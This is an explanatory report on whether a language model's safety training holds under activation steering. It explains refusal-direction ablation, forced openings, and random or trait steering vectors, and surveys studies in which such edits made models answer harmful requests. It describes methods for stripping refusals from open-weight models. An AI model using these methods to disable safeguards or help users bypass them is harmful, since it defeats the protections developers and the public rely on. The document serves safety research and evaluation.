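# Does safety training hold when a model's activations are altered instead of its prompt?

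## What is the difference between prompting a model and altering its activations?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build chat assistants first train the model on a huge body of writing (pretraining), then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. *Safety training* is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Most people use the finished model only by sending it a written request, the *prompt*, and reading the reply.

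Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can also influence it by changing its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. *Activation steering* means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations partway through the computation to change the model's behaviour. The technique grew out of research into how models work internally, and *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) lists tone, factual accuracy and safety among the things people now adjust with it. Steering also often makes a safety-trained model do things it refuses to do when someone simply asks.

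How much that matters depends on what steering does to a model that a prompt doesn't. Explaining the difference requires some background on how the model computes.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Beam, which the company Reflection AI released in 2026, is a convenient example because it is an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone can download and run its *weights*. Weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Beam's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026).

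For each token the model looks up a starting vector, 5,120 numbers long in Beam. The vector then goes through a stack of *layers*, of which Beam has 52. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a result and adds it on, so that the vector is a running sum of everything computed so far for that token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. With x for the stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out some rescaling, the layer does this:

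x′ = x + Attention(x, streams of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + Network(x′)

Each token has its own stream. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which follows the streams through a small model step by step, compares them to parallel rivers connected only by attention. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

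Steering works so easily because each layer adds its output to the stream. According to Elhage and colleagues, information in the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of a vector that a person adds from outside, so every later layer computes from a stream that contains it. Beam's design divides the running sum by the square root of the number of contributions to stop it from growing, but this shrinks all contributions alike, so the outside vector keeps its share of the sum.

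Reading Beam's residual stream once per layer gives 52 × 5,120 = 266,240 numbers for each token. A person writing a prompt chooses only one of 151,936 tokens at each position, and the model computes the rest. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a similar imbalance, with 36 layers of 2,880 numbers each and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

### What safety training optimises

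Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for its model GPT-5. The model first learns from examples of good replies. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. For a safety-related prompt the score is

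reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. Detailed instructions for something dangerous may be perfectly helpful, but with a safety factor of 0 they earn 0. A refusal that points to a harmless alternative might get, say, 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so earns 0.6. The graders arrive at both factors from the prompt and the final reply.

Beam's training differs in the details but scores the same kind of thing. Its grader passes replies that answer harmless requests and replies that refuse harmful ones or redirect them towards something safe. When a prompt disguises its purpose (a *jailbreak*), the grader is also given that purpose. For the example replies, Reflection AI worked in rounds. In each round it trained a model, generated prompts that drew harmful answers or needless refusals from it, and added the successful prompts to the next round's data. This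 was a serious search for weaknesses, but only through text. In the company's own conversational tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The first figure implies that it answered about 11% of harmful requests. This share is the *compliance rate*, which papers often call the attack success rate.

Reflection AI's account of training mentions activations as engineering telemetry, alongside measurements of how evenly the model used its parts. The safety score does not use activations directly. Safety training changes activations because it changes the weights that produce them, but a change in activations affects the score only if it changes the model's reply to a training prompt.

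### Why a prompt is not just a clumsy form of steering

A prompt also changes a model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this change by taking a reply that a model had written under an extra instruction and running it through the model twice, once with the instruction in front of it and once without. The difference between the two sets of activations is the exact change that the instruction caused at each token of the reply. One can therefore describe any prompt as a steering vector that the model itself computes.

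The vectors that prompts produced varied in strength from token to token. An instruction to be sycophantic (to tell users what they want to hear) shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Steering usually adds the same vector with the same strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte built a version that sets the strength separately for each token, and it beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks, which is decent evidence that the variation matters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) instead emphasizes what prompting and steering have in common, treating examples in a prompt and constant steering vectors as two ways of shifting the weight that a model gives to a concept.

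So the difference can't be that only one of them touches the activations. It lies in where the change comes from. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, put this compactly. In an ordinary run, the activation at a given token is a function F of that token and of the activations at earlier tokens, with the weights held fixed. Steering lets the model compute F and then adds something:

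ordinary run: activation = F(earlier activations, token)

steered run: activation = F(earlier activations, token) + a·v

Someone who only writes prompts chooses the tokens, and F computes everything else. If safety training has shaped F so that a harmful request produces activations that lead to a refusal, the prompt can avoid that refusal only through what F computes from its tokens. Altering the activations adds the term a·v to the stream without passing it through F first. The term then becomes part of the "earlier activations" for every token that follows.

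Mishra and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions about the model, the probability that a steered activation exactly matches one a prompt can produce is zero. There are only so many prompts of a given length, so prompts can produce only a scattered set of points in a continuous space of activations. The theorem covers only exact matches, and it would apply equally to a change in the tenth decimal place that altered no word of the reply. Steering therefore puts a model into states that no prompt produces, but some prompt may still come close to those states, or produce the same behaviour through different activations.

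### The arithmetic of steering

The most common way to compute the vector is the *difference of means*. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other. If one set is harmful and the other harmless, the result is the *refusal direction*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses.

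There are two standard things to do with such a vector, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use both. Write h for the activation at one token. *Addition* pushes h along a vector v, with a number a for the strength:

h′ = h + a·v

*Directional ablation* removes whatever part of h lies along a direction r, where r has length 1:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

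Here h·r is the dot product of the two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching entries. When r has length 1, h·r measures how far h extends in the direction r.

Two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Suppose the average activation is (2.2, 1.6) on harmful prompts and (1, 0) on harmless ones. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and dividing by 2 gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a token with activation h = (2, 1). Its component along r is

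h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

and ablation gives

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along r, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Adding 3r to the original activation instead gives (2, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), whose component along r is 5.

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation shifts each one by however much is needed to bring its component along r to zero. In a real model, ablation removes one dimension out of thousands and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged.

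Along r, the invented harmless average is 0.6 and the harmful average is 2.6. Ablation put the token at 0, below the harmless average, and addition put it at 5, far above the harmful one. Neither is a typical value for an activation. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation isn't guaranteed to produce a vector that is meaningful to the model, and reports that in one model with an unusual architecture, the output became nonsense.

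Directions can also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a long list of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Each component, or *feature*, has its own direction in the space of activations, and people can often name what that direction represents. A feature's direction can replace v or r in the formulas above.

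### The range of interventions

The table lists ways to change what a model does, ordered roughly by how much access they need, with steering in the middle.

| Intervention | What the person sets | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of the request | No trace |
| Forced opening | The first words of the reply as well | No trace |
| Activation change | Some of the activations, directly | No trace |
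| Weight edit | Some of the weights, by calculation | Permanent |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights, by further training | Permanent |

A forced opening makes the model continue from an opening it did not write, such as one that already agrees to the request. The opening is still text, and the model still computes every activation itself. Developers can use ordinary training to defend against it. For example, Reflection AI trained Beam on conversations that already contained harmful material, teaching it to recover and refuse what came next.

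Below that line in the table, the person needs *white-box access*, the ability to read and change a model's weights or activations. With *black-box access*, a person can only send text and read replies. The order isn't strict, because some companies let customers fine-tune models they can't download. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) draw the boundary in the same place, and use *tampering* for changes to activations or weights that bring out behaviour a developer has tried to suppress. A *tamper-resistant safeguard* is a protection built into the weights and designed to survive such changes. *Latent adversarial training* prepares a model for them by disturbing its activations during training while rewarding good behaviour.

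The table makes activations and weights look more separate than they are. Arditi and colleagues showed that ablating a direction throughout a run is mathematically equivalent to a fixed edit of the weights, so evidence about that kind of ablation also applies to a modified copy that someone could save and share. Fine-tuning changes the weights without needing a direction. OpenAI reported using post-training to teach its gpt-oss models to refuse, and warned in the same document that once the weights were public, determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away and the company could not take the models back.

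### The question in precise form

Developers mostly judge a model by sending it prompts and grading the replies. Each prompt puts the model into certain internal states, and the reply shows how it behaves in them. Untested prompts would produce other states, and there are too many prompts to test them all. Beam's vocabulary allows more than 10¹⁰³ different strings of just 20 tokens. Che and colleagues conclude that testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Steering also puts the model into states that no prompt produces exactly.

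The question is then this: does good behaviour on every prompt tested imply good behaviour in internal states that no tested prompt produced?

Training a model to refuse harmful prompts doesn't guarantee that it will refuse when its activations are altered, because a function's values at some points don't determine its values elsewhere. But safety training works only because models generalise, refusing requests that appear nowhere in their training data. This generalisation might extend to altered activations, at least to mildly altered ones, and experiments are needed to find out how far. They have to check what the model writes as well as whether it refuses, since a model altered so much that it produces gibberish has stopped refusing but hasn't helped anyone do harm.

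## Will a safety-trained model do under steering what it refuses to do when asked?

Most of the open-weight chat models that researchers have tested will comply under steering with requests they otherwise refuse. In the basic experiment, researchers give a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it answers when simply asked, when the prompt includes text meant to make it comply, and when it is steered. Steering yields anywhere from 3 extra answers in 100 requests to about 520 in 572. Most of that spread probably comes from how the researchers built their steering vectors, but some comes from how they counted answers.

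### An early attempt

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The model refused every blatantly harmful request, so they had another language model reword a public set of such requests to sound more innocent, and kept 100 of the results for testing. The unmodified model answered 39 of them. Roughly ten of the 100 had lost their harmful content in the rewording, and the model answered nearly all of those. It answered about 3 in 10 of the rest.

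Telling the model to comply did not make it answer more requests. It answered 38 when each request came after a long series of statements saying that the model agrees to respond. Statements saying the opposite lowered the count to 25. From a safety point of view, this is how a model should behave.

Steering directly against refusal raised the count from 39 to 42 out of 100 requests. The paper describes this as a boost of 7.7%, which is correct as a ratio (3 ÷ 39 ≈ 0.077), but the difference of three requests is smaller than the standard error. For a rate of 39% measured on 100 requests, that error is √(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or about 5 requests. As a control, the experiment also tested a vector representing a user who prefers coffee to tea, which raised the count to 45. Since this unrelated vector raised the count more, the sensible conclusion is that this refusal vector had no measurable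 effect. A preliminary check on Google's Gemma 7B, with a more generous way of counting, gave a similar result, with 73% for steering against refusal and 78% for the coffee vector.

The bigger effects came from vectors that described the user. Subtracting a "selfish user" vector raised the count to 53, and subtracting "unlawful" or "close-minded" raised it to 48. The researchers tried more than two dozen descriptions, adding and subtracting each, so the top score is probably partly due to luck. A written introduction presenting the user as curious achieved some of the same effect, getting 46 answers. Still, 53 is well above 39, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a plausible reason. When they had the model put its own altered activations into words, subtracting "selfish" produced more innocent accounts of what the user wanted. For example, the model described a request for misinformation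 about a current event as a fictional study meant to encourage critical thinking.

On this evidence alone, steering looks like a modest improvement on a well-chosen prompt.

### Why a different vector did so much better

Arditi and colleagues got a very different result with the refusal direction. They tested 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, on 100 harmful requests. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction cut refusals and brought out harmful replies across the whole set. The figures for Llama-3 8B show the size of the effect and compare ablation with two alternatives:

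| Llama-3 8B | Replies with a refusal phrase | Replies judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95% | 97% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 1% | 15% |
| Refusal direction subtracted | 1% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful examples | 0% | 8% |

When the researchers added the direction while the models were handling harmless requests, the models refused those too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction can therefore cause refusals as well as prevent them. This is much better evidence that it has something to do with refusal than a drop in refusals alone, since a vector that merely damaged the model might also cause a drop.

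The most likely reason this worked when the earlier refusal vector failed is a difference in where the two vectors came from. Ablation and subtraction gave almost the same results on Llama-3 8B, so the choice between them doesn't explain it. The choice of model doesn't either, because Llama 2 13B was one of the 13. After a weight edit equivalent to ablation, it answered 61.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, when run without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). However, the two studies used different requests, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

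A difference of means picks up whatever differs between two sets of runs. Ghandeharioun and colleagues made their refusal vector from yes-or-no questions about refusing. They ran the model with "yes" filled in as the answer, then with "no", and averaged the difference. The model doesn't refuse anything in these runs. It only processes questions about refusing, and the most obvious difference between the runs is whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

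Their own measurements support this reading. They built a second vector in the same way from questions about complying, which ought to point the opposite way from the refusal vector. Cosine similarity measures this: it is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The two vectors had a positive similarity at every layer the researchers plotted. To see what that implies, suppose that the vectors share a part y that comes from answering "yes", and differ in a part s, at right angles to y, that comes from refusing:

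refusal vector = y + s

compliance vector = y − s

cosine similarity = (|y|² − |s|²) / (|y|² + |s|²)

If the similarity were 0.5, for example, |y|² would be three times |s|², so three quarters of the refusal vector's squared length would have to do with saying yes. Real activations are messier, but any positive similarity means the shared part is larger than the part about refusing. Subtracting such a vector mostly pushes the model along a direction that has little to do with whether it answers a harmful request.

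Arditi and colleagues instead used actual requests, both harmful ones that the model was about to refuse and harmless ones that it was about to answer. They tested the candidate vectors on separate requests and kept the one that best removed refusal, provided that it also induced refusal when added and changed little on harmless requests. They mention an earlier study by Panickssery and colleagues that fits the same explanation, in which vectors from multiple-choice questions changed refusal in multiple-choice tests but not in long answers.

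Steering vectors built the same way can vary a lot in how well they work. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports 24 vectors aimed at refusal in the small model Gemma-2-2B. The best got harmful answers to 96.9% of requests, but only three did better than 70%. A failed steering experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, since the vector may just have been a poor one.

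Even ablating a good direction didn't remove refusal completely. With Meta's standard system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the edited Llama 2 13B answered only 6.9% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 61.0% without the prompt. Under the same system prompt, adding strings of characters that a computer search had tailored to each request got 28.0% answered. So Llama 2 had some way of turning safety instructions into refusals that didn't depend on the ablated direction. Alibaba's Qwen models didn't. The edited Qwen 7B answered 79.2% with its own short system prompt and 75.5% with Meta's. Arditi and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Llama 2's remaining resistance offers little protection, because a person who can alter a model's activations can also delete its system prompt.

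### A model that refused in text and complied under steering

All of these models had ordinary safety training, and most of them have known weaknesses to text as well. Steering tells us more when it breaks a model that text doesn't. Mishra and colleagues included one such case when they put the same 572 harmful requests to seven models in three ways:

| Model | Just asked | Forced opening | Steered |
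|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

For the first six models, steering reveals little that testing with text doesn't. The ordinary Llama-3-8B complies with only 3.8% of requests when simply asked, but with 92.8% after a forced opening, so any developer who tried a forced opening would find the problem without steering.

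The last row is the most important. This version of Llama-3-8B had gone through latent adversarial training, and it answered none of the 572 requests, with or without the forced opening. By the usual rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of trials), the true rate on similar requests without steering is probably below about 0.5%. Under steering, the same model answered about 520 of the 572. Someone who ran only the two text tests would have given it a perfect score and missed how it behaves when its activations change.

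Training of this kind is meant for altered activations, yet it lowered the compliance rate under steering only from 99.0% to 91.0%.

The row shows that good behaviour on these text tests didn't carry over to altered activations. However, the tests used only two ways of asking, so a more inventive prompt might get past the model too.

The table's forced-opening result for Llama-3.1-8B is puzzling, because another study got a much lower one. The study of vectors optimised on a single example ran the same kind of comparison on that model, using HarmBench requests. Steering got 93.1%, close to the 100.0% in the table, but a forced opening got only 30.0%, against 98.1% in the table. The two studies used different openings and requests, and either could account for some of the gap. They also scored the replies differently.

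### What a compliance rate counts

Mishra and colleagues scored replies by *substring matching*. A program searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counts the reply as a refusal if it finds one and as compliance if it doesn't. This takes almost no time or money, even in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which applies a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 replies. The same paper warns that the method can err in both directions, since a model can use a stock phrase and then comply, or refuse in words that aren't on the list.

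Arditi and colleagues give examples of altered models' replies that substring matching misclassifies. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one model explained that it is round. Another answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe based on baking soda. Substring matching counts both replies as compliance because neither contains a refusal phrase, although neither would help anyone do harm. It counts a third model's reply as a refusal because the model began by saying that it could not help with breaking into a laboratory, even though it then outlined how to do so.

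For this reason they also used an *automatic judge*, a second language model that reads each reply and labels it safe or unsafe. In the table for Llama-3 8B above, 99% of replies after ablation had no refusal phrase but only 85% were unsafe, so about one in seven apparent successes was harmless. If the same proportion held for the model with latent adversarial training, about 78% of its replies would be unsafe, not 91%. That is a guess, because steering may disrupt a specially trained model more than an ordinary one, but the true figure would have to be far lower to show that the model's safety training had held.

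Ablation might only stop a model from producing stock refusal phrases, in which case its responses would pass a substring-matching test even though it was still refusing. Arditi and colleagues checked this by asking an ablated model to write out a standard refusal sentence, and it did so without trouble.

Incoherent replies can raise or lower the measured compliance rate, depending on how they are scored. Suppose a heavily steered model gives 60 harmful answers, 25 replies of gibberish and 15 refusals. Substring matching gives a compliance rate of 85%, because the gibberish contains no apology. A judge looking for harmful content gives 60%. Discarding the gibberish first gives 60 out of 75, or 80%.

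Judges also differ in what they look for. The one in the Llama 2 13B experiment checked whether a reply started to answer or showed willingness to answer, so a model that said "Sure!" and then stopped would have counted as complying. Partial answers raise a similar problem even without steering. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests leading models on prompts about biological research, sorts replies into five grades. For the same set of replies, the refusal rate is 30.2% if partial answers count as compliance, and 47.3% if partial and non-responsive replies both count as refusals.

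Compliance rates depend on the choice of requests as much as on the scoring. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.7% of requests in the table of seven models, but 8% in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which used a different set. A steered model's compliance rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's rate before steering, on the same requests and with the same scoring.

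### Do automatic judges agree with people?

Raw agreement between a judge and a person can mislead, because two raters who guess will often agree by accident. Researchers therefore tend to report Cohen's κ (kappa), which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), people rechecked a judge's verdicts on replies chosen to be hard to classify. They agreed with 91% of the verdicts on whether a reply was unsafe. If chance agreement is 50%, κ is (0.91 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.82. They agreed with 79% of the verdicts on whether the model had wrongly refused a harmless request, which gives a κ of 0.58.

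Other checks of automatic judges are mostly reassuring. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 replies to jailbreak attempts and agreed on 93.4% of them. Three automatic judges agreed with the experts 88.5% to 97.1% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The most relevant check is in a steering study, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026). Human raters judged whether replies gave real help with the harmful request, and their agreement with each other was κ = 0.80. The study's main judge had a κ of 0.90 with the raters' shared verdict on 97 replies, and three other judges ranged from 0.74 to 0.94.

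The same raters labelled whether each reply was coherent. They agreed on 85.2% of replies, but κ was only 0.24. Nearly all the replies were coherent, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 81%, a figure calculated from κ and the observed agreement. This leaves the reliability of such labels unknown for heavily steered models, where coherence matters most.

Agreement was much lower in the Llama 2 13B study. Krippendorff's α, a related measure that also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.415 among the human raters and 0.378 with the judge included. The replies came from an experiment that read answers out of the model's earlier layers, which made them less fluent and presumably harder to classify. Even so, the low agreement is another reason to ignore a difference of three requests.

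Substring matching agrees least with human labels. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026; "abliteration" is slang for editing refusal out of a model's weights) cites a benchmark in which its κ with human labels was only 0.37, compared with 0.61 for WildGuard, a widely used judge, and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned for judging. In Young's own data on altered models, substring counts matched WildGuard's on average but were off by 7 percentage points for a typical model. Young also cites a comparison on six unmodified models in which substring matching stayed within 5.5 points of a strong judge, and suggests that large gaps may appear only in modified models, which would make substring matching least reliable in the experiments this report covers.

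Errors of this size wouldn't change the main findings. A measurement error of 7 or even 15 points can't account for a rise from 0% to 91%, or from 3% unsafe replies to 85%. But it could easily produce a difference between two steering methods, or between an older and a newer model.

### Complying is not the same as helping

A judge can tell whether a reply looks like harmful help, but it usually can't tell whether the instructions would work. They might not work because steering may have damaged the model, or because the model may never have known how to do the task.

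Arditi and colleagues checked for damage by testing the edited models on general knowledge, science and mathematics. Ablation lowered scores by less than one point on average, with a few exceptions (Qwen 7B's mathematics score fell by 6.3 points). Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, fell by between 1.0 and 5.9 points for all 13 models. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so a model that no longer refuses may well answer them differently.

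Subtracting the direction and ablating it led to nearly identical compliance rates, but subtraction damaged the model more. The damage shows up in the model's *loss*, which is higher the worse it predicts a text. On ordinary replies that Llama-3 8B had written itself, loss was 0.195 without intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction. On a harmful request, subtraction brings the activations close to those of a harmless one, but on a harmless request the same shift pushes them well outside their normal range.

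What an altered model does also depends on what it already knew. Young cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but barely changed the model's capability, with its score on security tasks rising from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also cites a study by Carleo and colleagues in which altered coding models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

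Getting a model to comply can also make its answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues, cited by Young, found that some jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92% in models trained to refuse harmless topics. That result concerns prompts, so it may not apply to steering. Ablation seems to reduce accuracy less, at least on ordinary exams. But those exams contain no harmful tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a steered model helps with one.

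For the small models in the table of seven, a compliance rate near 100% shows how fragile refusal is, but it is little evidence of danger. A model with half a billion weights can't help much even if it agrees to everything. The same rate is more worrying in a more capable model.

### Newer and larger models

Refusal doesn't seem to be harder to remove from larger models. Among the Qwen models that Arditi and colleagues edited, compliance on HarmBench rose from 7.0% to 79.2% for the version with 7 billion weights, and from 8.5% to 78.0% for the version with 72 billion. A later study of 24 open models by Hadetskyi and colleagues, which Young cites, also found that size did not predict how easily refusal could be removed. The safety training method and the architecture were better predictors.

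Newer models are not reliably more resistant than older ones. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the pair and the technique, the share of refusals the newer model kept ranged from 26 percentage points lower to 37 points higher than the older model's.

Few other kinds of model have been tested. The 13 models with a known refusal direction date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for the best proprietary models or for later ones. The largest model in the seven-model comparison has 8 billion weights, and only one of the seven had training meant to help it withstand altered activations. Mishra and colleagues tested only models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, because steering vectors are harder to extract from reasoning models. A model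 that reasons at length has more chances to notice that a request is harmful and stop complying, or to find reasons to continue, and these experiments don't show which is more common.

The gap in evidence is even wider for closed models. *RefusalBench* and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* both test recent models from the leading companies, but only through text, because outsiders can't access the activations. Only the companies and any evaluators they give white-box access to can try the same requests on those models under steering.

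## Does steering have to target safety in order to weaken it?

Steering can weaken safety without targeting it. Researchers have weakened refusal with vectors meant to change a model's personality or output format, and even with random vectors. The effect is usually much smaller than that of a vector built to remove refusal, often only a few extra answers per hundred harmful requests, but it grows when the request also contains a jailbreak. A company that steers its chatbot towards a friendlier tone could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing.

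### Random directions and harmless features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first steered models with random vectors, which have no meaning. The models refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, when unsteered. The researchers then tried 1,000 random vectors on each model, testing every vector on every request. Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%. Judge error explains little of this compliance, because the automatic judge counted gibberish as safe, and people who rechecked 100 replies it had called harmful agreed on 94.

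Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with random vectors produced compliance rates of 1–13% across models and requests. The first version of their study, from September 2025, reported 2–27%. They don't explain the change, but it is probably because the later version uses gentler steering. That steering was weak enough that Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 1%. When they instead chose the strength that produced the most compliance, random vectors raised the rate to roughly 25% on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

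Next they tried 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that the interpretability company Goodfire had trained for Llama-3.1-8B. Compliance was again 4.6%. On the one request where they tested features and random vectors under identical conditions, compliance was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with the features. The most effective features represented things like brand identity, lists of options, and verbs such as "might" and "could". A feature for Portuguese made the model reply in Portuguese, but the model also stopped refusing. When they used the brand-identity feature through Goodfire's public steering service at default settings, the model wrote a scam email directly below a note that it wouldn't write one.

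Testing every feature and blocking the dangerous ones would be difficult. Of the 1,000 features, 817 worked on at least one of the 100 requests, but the best worked on only 35. Knowing that a feature worked on a request about fraud, for example, did little to help predict whether it would work on one about malware. A feature can therefore pass a long safety test and still prove dangerous on the next request. Blocking every feature that ever failed the test would remove about four fifths of them after 100 requests, and more as the test grew.

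Some features are riskier than others, though. If each had the same 4.6% chance of working on every request, about 99% of them would have worked at least once (1 − 0.954¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99), and practically none would have worked on 35. A company could sensibly block the worst features, but blocking all 353 that worked on five or more requests would still leave 464 that worked on between one and four.

### Ordinary traits and the refusal direction

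Developers are more likely to steer towards a personality trait than in a random direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy and openness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed each vector as the difference between the model's mean activations on multiple-choice answers that showed the trait and on answers that didn't.

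In the most striking case, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4% of harmful requests unsteered, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when a simple jailbreak accompanied the steering. Steering without a jailbreak usually had a smaller effect, changing compliance by less than 15 points, and for this model the average change across traits and strengths was only 3.3 points. With a jailbreak that told the model how to begin its reply, the average was 20.6 points.

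Steering towards some traits made models safer. Across all the tests, the largest rise in compliance with harmful requests was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights or a willingness to coordinate with other AIs lowered compliance. A trait's meaning to people is evidently a poor guide to how its vector affects refusal.

Li and colleagues found a better guide in the angle between the trait vector and the refusal direction. If θ is the angle between a trait vector v and the refusal direction r, adding a·v to an activation h changes its component along r by

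(h + a·v)·r − h·r = a(v·r) = a|v| cos θ

A steering vector that overlaps only slightly with r can still weaken safety if it is long. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average component along r was 2.6 for harmful requests and 0.6 for harmless ones. If a·v has length 10 and a cosine of −0.1 with r, only 1% of its squared length lies along r, but adding it lowers the component along r by 1. The average for harmful requests then falls to 1.6, halfway to the original average for harmless ones.

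The same arithmetic may explain why jailbreaks and steering reinforce each other. Suppose the model refuses whenever the component is above 1.2, and a jailbreak lowers it by 0.8. For the average harmful request, the jailbreak alone lowers the component to 1.8 and steering alone lowers it to 1.6, so the model refuses in either case. Together they lower it to 0.8, and the model complies.

Real models fit this account fairly well. Under the jailbreak that dictated the start of the reply, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relationship in this test but did in the other two. These percentages are rough because each model had only about nine vectors.

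When Li and colleagues removed the overlap with r from the trait vectors, the average change in compliance shrank by only about 15–25% in the five larger models. For Qwen2.5-14B under the same jailbreak, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. One explanation they offer is that refusal depends on several directions. A vector that opposes one of them may tend to oppose the others too, so the cosine would predict the change in compliance well even though r accounts for only a small part of it. Later layers may also turn what remains of the vector after the removal into a change along r.

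The features in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment support the same conclusion. The 30 most effective had an average cosine of just 0.027 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so the overlap was hardly more than expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering doesn't work by simple alignment with the refusal direction. But they also found that combining vectors that each worked on a single request produced a vector that worked on many requests. This suggests that the vectors share some weak component that a cosine with one known direction doesn't detect.

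### Can one remove the damage and keep the trait?

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better direction to remove from the trait vector. They optimised the direction so that removing it would make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, while preserving the trait and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. The table gives compliance with harmful requests, averaged over three traits and seven test scenarios.

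| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steered towards a trait | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Same, with the refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Same, with the learned direction removed instead | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned direction did far better than the refusal direction, including on kinds of jailbreak not used in the search. This is good evidence that a developer can keep a trait without making the model less safe.

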